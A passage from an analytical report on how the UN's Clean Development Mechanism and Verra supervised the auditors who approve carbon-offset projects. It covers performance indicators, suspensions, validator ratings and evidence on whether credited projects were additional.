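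Schneider and Mohr point out that the December plan omitted conflicts of interest and fraud, which the September outline had listed as categories of non-compliance. The indicators could still capture the result of client pressure if somebody noticed a bad approval, but they would count it the same way as an honest mistake.

The policy was only partly in use by July 2010, three years after it began. The secretariat was calculating indicators from January 2010 onwards and reporting them to the Board and the validators. The Board had set thresholds in March, but the promised catalogue of sanctions did not exist and the public had seen no results.

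### How the severity indicator worked

To calculate I2, the secretariat first listed the issues in every request that had gone to review and gave each one a weight. For requests to register a project, the weights were as follows:

| Weight | Examples |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Board's rule was missing or ambiguous |
| 1 | Inconsistent or incomplete information |
| 2 | Late corrections, or a problem marked as solved without explanation |
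| 3 | Public consultation not carried out properly; errors unlikely to change the validator's opinion |
| 4 | No visit to the site and no justification; incomplete monitoring plan |
| 5 | Failure to spot a non-additional project; wrong baseline |

The zero weight protected validators from blame for the Board's own unclear guidance, which was one of their main complaints. The secretariat then added up the weights and divided by the number of requests on which the Board had reached a final decision, including those that had never gone to review:

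I2 = sum of the weights of all issues ÷ number of completed requests

Suppose a validator has 20 completed requests, four of which went to review. In one, it missed a non-additional project (weight 5) and filed inconsistent documents (1). In another, it skipped the site visit (4), and in the other two it left out information (1 each). The weights add up to 12, so I2 is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6.

The Board set two thresholds for registration, 0.5 and 3.0. At 0.5, a validator had to analyse the causes of its errors and correct them, as the firm in the example would. At 3.0, the secretariat would propose a spot check to the Board. The firm in the example would reach 3.0 if its weights added up to 60, the equivalent of 12 wrong decisions on additionality in 20 projects.

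If a validator misjudges additionality in a share *p* of its projects and makes no other mistakes, I2 equals 5*p*. It reaches 0.5 when *p* is 10% and 3.0 when *p* is 60%. A validator could therefore misjudge additionality, the scheme's central requirement, in up to 60% of its projects before anyone had to propose a spot check. Schneider and Mohr, who made this calculation, thought this contradicted the Board's declared long-term aim of "zero-tolerance". For requests to issue credits, the thresholds were 0.5 and 1.5, so errors that led to wrong credits could affect up to 30% of requests before a spot check was proposed.

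The 60% figure is too harsh in one respect, because a validator that gets additionality wrong will often make other mistakes in the same file, and these count too. If each bad file had issues weighing 10 in total, the upper threshold would correspond to 30% of projects.

I2 is too lenient in another way, because the secretariat could only count errors that somebody had found. If a validator is wrong about additionality in a share *p* of its projects, and the Board and secretariat catch a share *d* of those errors, I2 is 5*pd*. With *d* at one half, a validator that was wrong about every project would score 2.5 on those errors alone, which is below the threshold.

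The Board had deliberately chosen lenient thresholds. Under its plan, the thresholds were to avoid "major and unmanageable disruption to the CDM accreditation system" and come down over time. Just under two thirds of the projects in Schneider and Mohr's 2010 sample needed corrections or were rejected. By a rough calculation, even if all of these had gone to review, the issues in each would have needed an average weight of about 4.7 for the typical validator to reach 3.0. The upper threshold was designed to catch firms that were much worse than the rest, although the Board was then dissatisfied with nearly all of them.

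### Missing sanctions and the backup validator

Until 2010 the Board had few measures between requesting corrections and suspending a validator. The countries had allowed it to charge for reviews, and its 2009 outline listed such charges as a possible sanction, but no rule yet set out when they would apply. In September 2009 the Accreditation Panel called the Board's ad hoc way of setting the terms of suspensions "non-sustainable" and recommended clear criteria, as well as other sanctions that could replace a suspension.

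The duty to replace excess credits should have been the strongest deterrent. Schneider and Mohr found that no validator had replaced any CERs by 2010, despite the severe non-conformities. In the four suspension cases, the Board had identified no wrongly issued credits to replace. The rule was also awkward to use because it did not cover firms in good standing. The Board could make a validator replace credits for one bad report only if it also stopped the firm's new submissions for every other client.

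Harm to clients was a more general obstacle to suspensions. The Panel noted that at the end of 2008 some sectors had three or fewer accredited validators, so developers had little choice and faced long delays. Suspending one of those firms for a year would have harmed many projects that were not at fault.

To get around this problem, the Panel suggested that the Board directly hire a backup validator to finish a suspended firm's work. It also considered compulsory contract terms and insurance to cover clients' losses. A backup would have made long suspensions easier to impose, and therefore a more credible threat. It would also have tested, on a small scale, audits that developers didn't pay for, although the Panel advised in the same report against having the Board hire all validators. The Panel recommended only further analysis of the backup, along with finer-grained partial suspensions.

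By then the shortage was easing. The Board had accredited more firms during 2009, and the Panel thought that developers would still have a choice if one or two were suspended. The following March, the Board suspended TÜV SÜD and KEMCO together for 18 weeks, compared with 11 or 12 weeks for the earlier suspensions. This fits the idea that the shortage had held the Board back before, but TÜV SÜD's faults were also more serious.

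### Close control of projects

The Board seems to have been much better at checking projects than at supervising validators. According to CDM Watch, the Board was originally expected to intervene only in exceptional cases. Once validators' work proved unreliable, the Board had the secretariat screen every request for registration or credits. If the secretariat found an irregularity, the Board could demand corrections or reject the project. In Schneider and Mohr's sample of 915 projects submitted over two years, only 36% went through automatically.

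The charge of weak follow-up is therefore too broad. The Board often refused to take a validator's word about a particular project, but it was poor at turning those refusals into consequences for the validator. When it sent a file back, the developer waited longer for its credits and the secretariat did extra work. The validator risked annoying a client, but it faced no fine and, before 2010, no published score.

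Screening also could not fully replace a good validation. The secretariat worked mainly from documents from the developer and validator, whereas a validator could visit the site and question the staff. If the hydro plant's sales forecast was well documented but too low, the validator was better placed to discover the error.

### Liability, later suspensions and the indicators after 2010

The Board began work on a more usable liability rule in November 2009. Before the countries met in December 2010, it asked them for authority to apply an interim procedure and to reconsider the requirement that a validator be suspended first, IISD reported. The countries agreed, according to a UNFCCC timeline, that the Board should adopt a procedure, but a year later they asked it to revise its draft.

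The revised version, the CDM Executive Board's *Recommendation of the Executive Board of the clean development mechanism* (2012), would have extended liability to validators in good standing, but they would have had to replace excess CERs only if the excess resulted from professional negligence or fraud. It would have covered only reports submitted after the rule took effect, which was planned for January 2013, and complaints would have had to come within three years of the report. It would have exempted all the work that DNV, SGS and TÜV SÜD had done before their suspensions.

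Outsiders, such as campaign groups or neighbours of the project, would have had to deposit $10,000 to complain, refundable if the Board opened a review. With the standard time allowed for each step, a case would take about six months before the Board's decision became open to appeal, and the validator would then have another 90 days to hand over the credits. The draft was fairer to validators than strict liability, because additionality is often a matter of judgement. It was also much less likely to cost them money. The Board submitted it to the countries for adoption at their meeting in Doha in late 2012.

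Suspensions continued after 2010. The CDM Executive Board's *Modalities of the suspension* records that the Board partially suspended the Japanese validator JACO in 2012, in nine sectors, after a hearing and an appeal.

The Board used the indicators less consistently. In late 2010 it adopted a full procedure, *Performance monitoring of designated operational entities*, and the secretariat produced six analyses, ending with UNFCCC's *Sixth analysis report to the CDM Executive Board* (2014). In November 2015 the Board paused the monitoring because validators were submitting so few requests. The pause had a statistical justification, since with five requests a single error on additionality moves I2 by a full point, but it left the Board without systematic monitoring for four and a half years.

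A revised procedure took effect in May 2020, as UNFCCC's *Revision of the Procedure* (2020) had proposed, with a one-year grace period before the public reports and most of the consequences applied. It sorted validators into green, yellow and red zones, and a red result on I2 now led to a spot check. The next analysis, UNFCCC's *Seventh annual analysis report to the CDM Executive Board* (2022), came eight years after the sixth.

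By then the CDM was winding down. UNFCCC's *Eleventh annual analysis report to the CDM Executive Board* (2026) covers the year to April 2025. Seven validators submitted 37 requests that year, compared with 96 requests from 17 validators the year before. None of the 37 went to review, so I2 was zero for every validator. I2 does not show whether the validators had become very good or the Board had stopped looking closely.

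The analysis reports that the secretariat found 8 of the 37 requests (22%) incomplete at its second, more detailed check, up from 7 of 96 (7%). With so few requests, the increase may be due to chance, but it does not support the analysis's conclusion that performance on incomplete submissions had improved.

### Supervision under the Paris Agreement

The CDM's successor, a crediting scheme under the 2015 Paris Agreement called the Article 6.4 mechanism, also relies on accredited validators. A Supervisory Body does the Board's job, and an Accreditation Expert Panel inspects the firms. UNFCCC's *Performance monitoring of the Article 6.4 designated operational entities*, in force since 9 October 2024, keeps most of the CDM's 2020 system, including the weights from 1 to 5 and the three zones. It also applies to CDM validators that verify projects transferred to the new scheme.

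Several of the gaps of 2010 have closed, at least on paper. If a validator is in the red zone on I2, the expert panel must start a spot check, whereas in 2010 the secretariat only proposed one and the Board could decline. Three consecutive yellow results trigger an extra performance assessment. The secretariat must prepare a public report on each six-month period. After any unsuccessful submission or review, whatever its score, a validator has 45 days to show how it has addressed the cause.

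The score has changed in a way that could hide a general decline. The secretariat now combines the severity of each issue with how often that kind of issue has occurred in the past. If a validator has had at least three reviews in a period, the secretariat compares its result with the average for all validators, and the red zone starts at 0.8. If every validator's result doubled, these comparisons would stay the same. This matters because Schneider and Mohr found the CDM's validators bunched fairly close together, which they took as a sign of problems common to all of them. With fewer than three reviews, the secretariat uses the validator's own result and the red zone starts at 10, so a general decline would still show.

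The actions listed in the procedure still include no fine and no duty to replace credits. The main score still depends on reviews, so an error that nobody notices does not affect it. Requests that the validator withdraws never count towards I1, and they count towards I2 only if the withdrawal comes after notice of a review. TÜV SÜD's failings were discovered through withdrawn projects. Today, a firm that approved projects despite its own doubts and withdrew them before notice of a review would keep a clean score unless an inspector happened to look at the files.

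## How often validators' approvals were overruled or later contradicted

The Board's performance indicators could count only errors that somebody noticed during a project's approval. Some outside researchers have counted how often the Board overruled a validator that had asked it to register a project. Others have examined registered projects and tried to work out whether developers would have built them without the credits. Their results suggest that the Board let through many more bad projects than it stopped.

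### The Board's decisions on the first 752 projects

Green coded the Board's decisions on all 752 projects that validators submitted for registration between December 2004 and June 2007. The Board registered 81% of them without objection. It objected to the other 144, requiring only small changes to the documents for 92 and opening a formal review of 52.

Green's counts of rejections are inconsistent. She writes that the Board rejected 20 projects, but also that it rejected 27 of the 52 it reviewed, which matches the total of her figures for individual validators. Her percentages for those 52 reviews imply 24 rejections. These counts give a low rejection rate, between 2.7% and 3.6%.

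DNV had the most rejections, 14, but it had also validated about half of all projects. Rejections equalled about 4% of registered projects for DNV and SGS, 2% for TÜV SÜD, and 10% for Bureau Veritas. The Spanish standards body AENOR had the highest rate, 14%, but that was two rejections against 14 registered projects, too few to support a conclusion about the firm. Green points out that the three largest firms may have had low rates because they did better work, or because they had become practised at presenting projects in a way that avoided a review.

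In principle, a second firm could expose a bad validation when it later verified the project's emission reductions. But the same firm had done both jobs in 79 of the 296 verifications that Green counted (27%), although the rules treated this as an exception. At DNV the share was 32%. Even a different firm did not reassess additionality during verification. By mid-2007 the Board had formally reviewed only six requests to issue credits and rejected two.

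### Grading the validators

In April 2007, near the end of the period Green studied, the UNFCCC secretariat began to assess every request for registration systematically. Schneider and Mohr (2009), in *A rating of Designated Operational Entities (DOEs)*, examined 900 projects from the following two years. The Board registered 41% of them automatically, about half the share in Green's data. It required corrections to 51% and rejected 6%.

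A change this large and sudden probably came mostly from the new screening. If so, many of the approvals that passed without comment before 2007 would have drawn objections under the later checks. Validators may also have become somewhat more careless as their workload grew, and the Board kept adding rules for them to follow.

Schneider and Mohr gave each project a score between −1 and +1. A project that the Board registered automatically scored 1, and a project that it rejected scored −1. If somebody had requested a review but the Board eventually registered the project, the score was

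0.9 − 0.3 × (rounds of corrections + formal reviews)

So a project that needed one round of corrections scored 0.6, and one that went through a formal review and two rounds of corrections scored 0. A validator's score was the average over its projects, and Schneider and Mohr turned it into a grade from A to F. They rated only the five firms with at least 40 completed projects. The results for 2009 were as follows:

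| Validator | Projects | Registered automatically | Rejected | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TÜV NORD | 49 | 35% | 2% | 0.66 | D |
| TÜV SÜD | 249 | 37% | 3% | 0.65 | D |
| DNV | 371 | 46% | 7% | 0.64 | F |
| SGS | 114 | 44% | 11% | 0.54 | E |
| Bureau Veritas | 42 | 24% | 12% | 0.43 | F |

DNV received an F because the 2009 rules automatically gave one to any firm that the Board had suspended in the previous six months, regardless of how its projects had fared. DNV's score would otherwise have earned it a D−, just behind the two TÜV firms. Schneider and Mohr dropped this rule in the second round and marked suspensions separately.

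The weights are partly subjective. Schneider and Mohr sent a questionnaire to 33 validators and other market participants and used the ten replies to help set the weights. Under their scheme, a validator whose every project needed one correction would score 0.6, the same as one that had 80% of its projects registered automatically and 20% rejected. A developer worried about delay might find the two about equally good, but the second seems much worse for the climate, because a firm that sends the Board one unacceptable project in five is probably also sending it some that the Board fails to catch.

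Schneider and Mohr's second rating covered the Board's decisions between April 2008 and March 2010 on 915 projects from 19 validators. The share of projects registered automatically had fallen from 41% to 36%, while corrections had risen to 57% and rejections to 7%. TÜV NORD again came first, with a score of 0.66 and a grade of D, and Bureau Veritas again came last, with 0.44 and an F. DNV, SGS and TÜV SÜD all received an E+.

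The decline was steeper than these figures suggest, because each rating covered two years and both ratings included the year from April 2008 to March 2009. If the Board decided on about the same number of projects each year, a five-point fall between the two averages means the share of automatic registrations was about ten points lower in the last year than in the first. Schneider and Mohr list several possible reasons: the Board may have become stricter, it had adopted a new manual and new guidance on investment analysis, and validators may have struggled to maintain quality as demand grew.

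In 2010 the share of automatic registrations ranged only from 30% at Bureau Veritas to 39% at SGS. Some of the differences in score could be due to chance. A rough calculation from the 2009 counts gives a margin of error of about ±0.05 for DNV, which had 371 projects, and about ±0.18 for Bureau Veritas, which had 42. With these margins, the scores of DNV and the two TÜV firms are too close to rank. The gap between them and Bureau Veritas is probably real, especially because Bureau Veritas also did badly in Green's earlier data.

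The ratings do not match the suspensions. DNV had the highest share of automatic registrations in the first round and SGS in the second, yet the Board suspended both. This can happen because a badly documented audit can still produce a file that the Board accepts.

The ratings also missed some of the most important evidence. Schneider and Mohr left out withdrawn projects, since they could not tell whether the validator or the developer had made the decision. The projects that TÜV SÜD approved despite its own doubts and then withdrew would therefore not have counted against it. They also could not count rejections in a validator's favor, since negative opinions were not public. Many weak projects never received a negative opinion anyway, because they stalled or the developer gave up. Even a full list of rejections would have been hard to interpret, because some validators screened out weak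 projects before starting work while others took on almost any project.

### Why the Board rejected projects

The Board cited a failure to demonstrate additionality in about 80% of the rejections that Schneider and Mohr examined. In the secretariat's own analysis, this failure was a primary reason for 92% of the requests for review that concerned major issues. Green reports that doubts about additionality made up 82% of the reasons for rejection in the earlier period, but her category is wider because it includes every objection to a baseline or a calculation method.

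For about 60% of the rejected projects, the Board thought key figures in the investment analysis lacked sufficient evidence. Developers of some Chinese hydropower projects assumed their plants would feed 20 to 25% less electricity into the grid than they generated. A reduction that large was enough to make the hypothetical hydro plant look additional. Other developers could not justify their cost of capital or the prices they assumed for materials and products.

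These are the cases in which a careful validator would have been most likely to object. A developer that understates its sales by a fifth needs a source for the figure, and a validator can ask for the engineering study or the loan application. Validators are harder to blame for some of the other rejections.

The Board rejected 14 Chinese wind farms in a dispute over feed-in tariffs, the guaranteed prices paid for their power. It suspected that the authorities had lowered the tariffs because they expected CDM credits to make up the difference. If so, the farms looked unprofitable only because the CDM existed, and they would probably have gone ahead without credits at the old tariff. The Board asked the developers to show that the lower tariffs had not reduced the incentive to invest, and several could not. If all 14 were among the 915 projects in the second rating, they made up more than a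 fifth of the rejections in that rating.

A validator would have needed to judge Chinese energy policy to foresee this outcome, and the Board's guidance did not help. In 2005 the Board had told developers that they could ignore clean-technology subsidies introduced after 2001 when demonstrating additionality, to avoid punishing countries for adopting good policies. But this meant that a wind farm could count as additional even if a subsidy had already made it profitable. The Board had a separate rule for policies that favoured dirtier technologies, but it was not clear whether that rule covered cutting a wind tariff.

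Validators also complained that the Board issued new guidance at nearly every meeting, sometimes after they had already submitted the project it affected, and that it might object to something in one request but ignore it in another. Schneider and Mohr accepted that the Board's decisions were not always consistent. They tried to separate clear breaches of existing rules from differences of interpretation but gave up, because the Board's published reasons were often too vague.

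A rejection therefore shows that the Board disagreed with the validator, and in most cases the Board seems to have had the better argument. Registration is weaker evidence that a validator was right, because the Board could easily miss anything the documents left out.

### Whether the registered projects were additional

The most quoted estimate comes from *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (2016), a study for the European Commission by Cames, Harthan and colleagues. They examined the CDM's rules on additionality and baselines, looked at how developers had applied them in samples of projects, and estimated how much credit income affected the profitability of each project type. They then judged how likely each type was to deliver reductions that were additional and not overestimated.

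Of the projects, 85% fell in the lowest of three categories and only 2% in the highest. Measured by the credits the projects could generate between 2013 and 2020, the shares were 73% and 7%. Wind and hydropower accounted for 4,372 of the 4,826 projects in the lowest category. The 111 projects in the highest category were industrial projects that destroy potent greenhouse gases at chemical plants and have no reason to exist except to earn credits.

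Cames and colleagues doubted that wind and hydropower projects depended on carbon credits. Income from the credits was small compared with the projects' other sums, a problem they describe as a poor signal-to-noise ratio. In the hydro example, the credits raise the return by about 2.2 percentage points, while the choice between the two sales forecasts changes it by 3.4. An analyst who doesn't know which forecast is right can't tell whether the project needed the credits to go ahead.

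The 85% is the share of projects belonging to types with a low likelihood of good credits, and some wind farms in that group may have needed the money from credits. Cames and colleagues did not investigate each project or compare validators. Their figure also fits the later years of the CDM better than the period before the suspensions. In 2007 about two thirds of the credits came from projects that had no other source of revenue, but such projects made up less than a quarter of the potential supply for 2013 to 2020. The study is also not entirely separate from the ratings, because its lead author works at the Öko-Institut, which published the ratings, and Lambert Schneider reviewed the study.

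In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (2025), Calel, Colmer and colleagues tested individual projects. They located 1,346 wind farms built in India between 1992 and 2013, 476 of them registered with the CDM. For each farm, they estimated the distance to the nearest electrical substation and used hourly weather data to estimate how much power it would produce. They compared each registered farm with unsubsidised ones built in the same state and year.

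Suppose *i* is a registered farm and *j* is an unsubsidised one. Calel and colleagues flagged *i* if they could find any *j* for which all three of these conditions held:

- *i* has a higher capacity than *j*;
- *i* is in a windier place than *j*;
- *i* is closer to a grid connection than *j*.

If a developer thought a wind farm worth building without credits, then a CDM wind farm that was larger, closer to a substation and on a site with a higher yield per megawatt should have been worth building without them too. For example, a 91.8-megawatt CDM wind farm opened in 2011 at Jangi, in the Indian state of Gujarat. In the same year, a developer completed an unsubsidised farm of only 7.5 megawatts ten miles away, three miles farther from a substation and on a site where each megawatt would yield about 5% less power.

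Calel and colleagues flagged 257 of the 476 farms, or 54%. These farms accounted for 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind power, about 27 million. The method misses any farm that did not need the credits but had no suitable neighbour to compare it with, so these numbers are minimums if the three conditions are sound.

They also compared the CDM with a simulated lottery that registered wind farms at random. Flagged farms received fewer credits under the lottery in more than 99% of the simulations, but the lottery registered fewer flagged farms in only 67%. The CDM's main problem was evidently that it favoured large farms, which earn the most credits and were the least likely to need them.

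The main objection to the method is that registered farms may have had costs that the data do not show. Calel and colleagues tried to meet it by making the comparison stricter in various ways:

| Comparison | Registered farms flagged | Credits to flagged farms |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 54% | 27.0 million |
| At least two inferior unsubsidised farms | 31% | 14.4 million |
| Same district and year | 30% | 12.8 million |
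| Same turbine manufacturer | 27% | 6.5 million |
| Same village and year | 13% | 4.2 million |
| Nearly the same capacity | 10% | 2.5 million |

Some of the decline occurs because many villages had no unsubsidised farm for comparison, so a registered farm there could not be flagged however profitable it was. The last row is more informative, because it shows that most of the result depends on size. Calel and colleagues have good reasons to think that large wind farms are more profitable, including cost data from their own sample. But small farms may sometimes have had a different purpose. A factory owner, for instance, might build one to secure the factory's power supply, even at a return too low to attract an investor to a large project. If this was common, the 54% figure is too high.

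Some developers might also have built their farms without credits, only smaller. As an extreme case, Calel and colleagues assumed that each flagged farm would otherwise have been only as large as the next biggest inferior farm that received no credits. Wasted credits then dropped to 8.3 million, and the lottery beat the CDM in only 28% of simulations. Even under this generous assumption, a good deal of money went to capacity that would have been built anyway.

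The CDM might still have reduced emissions overall if it had helped establish the Indian wind industry and so led to other wind farms. To make up for the flagged projects, each credit that went to the remaining farms would have had to save 2.12 tonnes of carbon dioxide. According to Calel and colleagues, that would mean those farms were responsible for half of all the wind power India built outside the CDM. This seems unlikely. Their estimate of 6.1 billion tonnes of extra emissions for the whole CDM is much less secure than the Indian result, because it assumes that every kind of project everywhere was as bad as Indian wind power.

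The working paper *Ex-post evaluation of the additionality of Clean Development Mechanism afforestation projects* examined tree-planting projects in Uganda, Moldova and Tanzania. It concluded that those in Uganda and Moldova were very likely fully additional, but that only about a quarter of the credits from the Tanzanian project were genuine. Three countries are too few for a general estimate. The paper also points out that the CDM fixed a project's baseline for a whole crediting period, during which conditions could change. An approved project could therefore turn out badly even if the validator was right about the baseline when it signed the report.

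### How much of this was the validators' fault

A registered project that was not additional had passed several checks. In India, the national authority first had to approve it. According to a leaked diplomatic cable quoted by Calel and colleagues, the authority took the developer "at his word" on additionality. Calel and colleagues write that validators then asked the Board to register practically every project that had its government's approval, and that the Board accepted more than 95% of these requests. The Board also had limited time, and in its busiest year it had to decide on nearly 15 requests per working day.

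The 95% approval rate is consistent with the low rate of automatic registration in the Öko-Institut ratings because the Board eventually registered most of the projects it sent back for corrections. These corrections do not necessarily show that supervision succeeded. A developer could supply a missing document or explain a figure better and still receive credits for a wind farm it would have built anyway.

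Calel and colleagues also found 124 wind farms that were built even though their developers had applied for credits without success. These farms had not needed the credits, so the process had reached the right result, although it is unclear whether the national authority, a validator, the Board or the developer had stopped the applications. Only 43% of these farms would have met the three conditions for flagging, compared with 54% of the registered ones. The screening seems to have removed smaller and less well-placed farms and kept the better investments, nearly the opposite of its purpose. Calel and colleagues mainly blame the Indian authority, which wanted projects that would contribute most to the country's development, and the Board's inability to check what it received.

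They also mention validators' conflicts of interest, but with thinner evidence. They cite the spot checks at DNV and the grades in the 2009 rating, including DNV's F, without explaining that DNV got the F because it had been suspended. The suspension therefore appears twice, once as an inspection result and once as what looks like an independent grade.

The rules caused some of the bad approvals. A validator that correctly followed the 2005 guidance on subsidies could approve a wind farm that Calel and colleagues would flag. Cames and colleagues concluded that the Board had simplified its rules in ways that let in doubtful projects, for example by declaring whole technologies automatically additional. Even an independent auditor would have had to approve projects that used those technologies.

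### Over-credited projects in the voluntary market

Companies that offset their emissions voluntarily usually buy credits from private schemes. Verra, a Washington organisation, runs the largest and has issued more than 1.3 billion credits. Its projects need approval from outside auditors, whom the developers hire and pay, as in the CDM.

Giles and Coglianese (2025) argue in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, published in *Science*, that auditors cannot guarantee the quality of carbon credits. In a longer paper behind the article, they identified the auditors of 95 Verra projects that earlier research or reporting had found to be significantly over-credited. Drilled, a climate news outlet, reports that these projects had gone through 305 audits and that 21 of Verra's 33 approved auditors had taken part. *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (Transparency International U.S., 2025) puts the share at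 64% of the auditors still active in December 2024.

On average, then, each project had passed about three audits, and Verra's staff had reviewed them as well. Giles does not find this surprising, given the number of judgements involved. In Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), she said she had counted more than 100 in a single audit. She also said that developers, auditors, registries and buyers all benefit when there are more credits.

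Verra objected that Giles and Coglianese had chosen 95 projects they already knew to be bad, out of 2,485, and had worked backwards from their conclusion. It added that they had relied on other people's studies and news articles without checking them, and that those sources did not blame the auditors. Verra divided the cases into three groups. It blamed the problems in a set of cookstove projects on alleged fraud by the developer's former chief executive, and those in the forest projects on its own earlier calculation methods, which needed updating and which it has since replaced. It accepted that there were real concerns about the auditors only in the third group, rice-growing projects meant to reduce methane. It suspended four auditors over 37 projects and presented this as proof that its supervision works.

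The objection about sampling is correct as far as it goes, since a sample of only over-credited projects can't show what share of all projects is over-credited or how often auditors get things wrong. The figure of 21 auditors out of 33 is also less striking than it seems, because if 33 firms had split 305 audits evenly, each would have done about nine and all 33 would have been on the list.

But Giles and Coglianese made a narrower claim, that an audit does not guarantee a good credit, and a collection of failures is suitable evidence for that. Far fewer than 95 failures would have been enough. They have since answered their industry critics, and reddmonitor reported the reply in *Caveat emptor*, under a headline that repeated their original conclusion.

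Verra's figures have a similar weakness. Verra says the 95 projects are less than 4% of the total, but this counts every unstudied project as sound. It also says that just four auditors validated most of the projects with problems. Those four may have been unusually bad, or they may only have done most of the validations. In the CDM, three firms did most of the validations, so they would probably have appeared in most lists of failures whatever the quality of their work. Verra would need to publish the four firms' share of all validations to settle the point.

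Its reply about causes is stronger. If a developer forged its data, or if Verra's own method produced inflated baselines for a forest, an auditor who followed the rules might have approved the project in good faith. But detecting false data is part of an auditor's job, so the failure to discover the fraud still needs explaining. The forest projects are more like the CDM's subsidised wind farms, where auditors had to check compliance with a rule that was itself too generous.

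### Why these studies cannot isolate the effect of payment

According to Energy Connects' *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025), Giles and Coglianese concluded that auditors can't vouch for projects when the companies they inspect select and pay them. The failures Giles and Coglianese collected are consistent with this, but none of these studies can measure the effect of developer payment, because none includes a comparison group of auditors paid by someone else.

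The error rate of a validator can be thought of as a sum:

error rate = level common to all validators + effect of developer payment + difference particular to the firm

A comparison between firms, such as the Öko-Institut ratings, can estimate the last term. The first two are the same for every firm, so the data show only their total. If validators wrongly approve 30% of the projects they submit, developer payment could account for 25 of those percentage points or none, and the ratings would be the same.

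The narrow spread between the five firms therefore does not help decide the matter. One would expect it whether they were all giving way to the same pressure from clients, struggling with the same unclear rules, or hiring from the same small pool of experts.

Changes over time are no more useful. The Board's rate of intervention rose sharply after 2007, but the screening, the rules and the number of projects all changed, while the payment arrangement did not. Including Verra adds more failures under a second regulator, but developers paid the validators there too.

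Some CDM buyers apparently advanced the validator's fee, so who paid may have varied, but nobody recorded it. A researcher who knew who had paid for each validation could compare the results, although buyers wanted approval too. The share of a validator's income that came from each developer might be more informative. If client pressure mattered, validators should have been more lenient with the developers who provided more of their income. The firms have those figures, but none of the studies had access to them. The best direct evidence comes from outside the carbon market, from an experiment in Gujarat that changed who paid pollution auditors.

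Verra considers the whole criticism misguided. It points out that the party that wants the certificate normally pays for financial audits, food inspections and environmental certification, and asks, "Who else would?" It thinks that supervision and safeguards matter more than who pays. That may be right, but it cannot be confirmed from the records of Verra and the CDM, because the party seeking the certificate paid for almost all the audits in them.

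## Three explanations of the failures and what each predicts

By 2010, people who studied the CDM or worked in it had blamed its poor audits on developers paying their own auditors, on weak supervision by the Board, and on unclear rules combined with a shortage of qualified staff. These explanations could all be true, but they predict different kinds of failure, and fixing one problem may do little about the others.

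### Developer payment

The most developed case against developer payment comes from delegation theory, which studies what happens when one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, with its own interests. Lund applies the theory to the CDM in *Dysfunctional Delegation* (2010). A principal can usually influence an agent by choosing and paying it. The Board relied on the validators' work as a principal would, but the developers chose and paid them. Lund argues that validators therefore had an economic incentive to pass projects, because this gave them a good reputation among potential clients.

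The CDM also lacked a safeguard that exists in some other markets where the client pays the auditor. If an auditor approves false company accounts, investors may lose money, so they have a reason to complain or sue. Lund points out that CDM buyers had no such reason, because they wanted the right to emission reductions and not the reductions themselves. This weakens Verra's comparison between offset audits and financial audits, although buyers in the voluntary market may worry about their reputations.

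Money can also influence auditors who are trying to be honest. People tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in ways that suit their own interests, often without noticing, which psychologists call self-serving bias. Bloomberg Law (2025) reported that Giles and Coglianese blame offset auditors' failures partly on "an unconscious bias to make findings that work to their client's advantage".

A small bias would be enough to change the result for the invented hydro plant. Suppose an engineer with no stake in the project would reduce the sales forecast by 12% to allow for dry years. The plant's return would then be about 8.5%, above the 8% benchmark, so the plant would not be additional. A validator who hoped the client was right might choose 16%, which would lower the return to about 7.9% and make the plant additional. Both reductions are defensible. The validator would have no doubts to write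 down, so an inspector would find nothing like the evidence of undue pressure at TÜV SÜD. For the same reason, the CDM's files can't show how common such bias was.

Market pressure rewards good paperwork more reliably than it rewards honest refusals. A validator known for sloppy files might have lost business, and Schneider and Mohr expected developers to prefer validators with good records if the Board published those records. But a developer with a weak project wants a validator that can get the project past the Board, and has no use for one that refuses it.

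Green (2007), in *Delegation to Private Actors*, also applied delegation theory to the CDM but was less critical than Lund, reporting mixed results on how well the Board could control validators. Lund did not think that changing who paid the validators would be enough, and also called for new rules on additionality that would make decisions less arbitrary.

### Weak supervision

Those who blame supervision can accept that clients pressure auditors, but they argue that a regulator can outweigh this pressure if it checks enough of the work and punishes the failures it finds. The Board did neither consistently. It kept its early spot checks anonymous, set very lenient thresholds for inspections, and never made a validator replace a credit.

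Validators responded when the Board acted. SGS rewrote its procedures and began to reassess its staff within weeks of a spot check, while the same developers continued to pay it. This is some evidence that supervision can change how a firm works without changing who pays it, although better procedures do not necessarily lead it to refuse more projects.

The Offset Quality Initiative's *Assessing Offset Quality in the Clean Development Mechanism*, a 2010 paper by a coalition of climate organisations and offset programmes, took the suspensions of DNV and SGS as a sign that supervision was improving. Schneider and Mohr's recommendations also fit this explanation fairly well. They recommended more transparency, stricter thresholds, a wider range of sanctions, training and clearer rules, but they did not recommend that anyone other than the developer hire the validators.

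The CDM Executive Board's lack of time was part of the problem. In its *Annual report of the Executive Board of the clean development mechanism* (2009), the Board admitted that it had to review "an unacceptably high proportion of projects" and struggled to find time for policy. This problem could reinforce itself, because poor validations created more casework, which left the Board less time to supervise validators and gave them less reason to improve.

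Weak supervision can also cause failures unrelated to pleasing clients. A firm that expects nobody to check its work can save money by skipping internal audits or sending junior staff, even if its client would prefer a thorough job.

### Unclear rules and scarce staff

The validators' association, the DOE/AIE Coordination Forum (2010), told the Board that interpretations of the CDM's requirements had kept changing. It complained that more than half of all projects regularly went to review for "incompetence", a term it thought the Board used much too broadly. A label applied to most of an industry's work is little help in identifying the careless firms, though most of the work may really have been poor.

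Some of the changes validators wanted would have taken little effort. In March 2010, *DOE / AIE Forum input to the call for public comments* asked the secretariat to share the checklists it used to screen files and its assessments of each request. Validators could then have checked their own work before submitting it and learned from earlier mistakes. The forum also wanted the Board to judge each request by the rules in force on the day of submission. Only two validators, DNV and ERM, had sent written contributions to the paper, so it may not represent the whole industry.

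Others confirmed part of the complaint. In its annual report, the Board describes a "learning-by-doing approach" of adding guidance as the need arose, and accepts that it had to become more systematic. In 2009 the Project Developer Forum asked the Board to stop applying decisions retroactively and to fill gaps in its guidance. The developers also asked for "rationalising" of the penalties for validators. They may have wanted this because suspensions delayed their projects, but a regulator should be cautious when companies ask it to reconsider the penalties for their own auditors.

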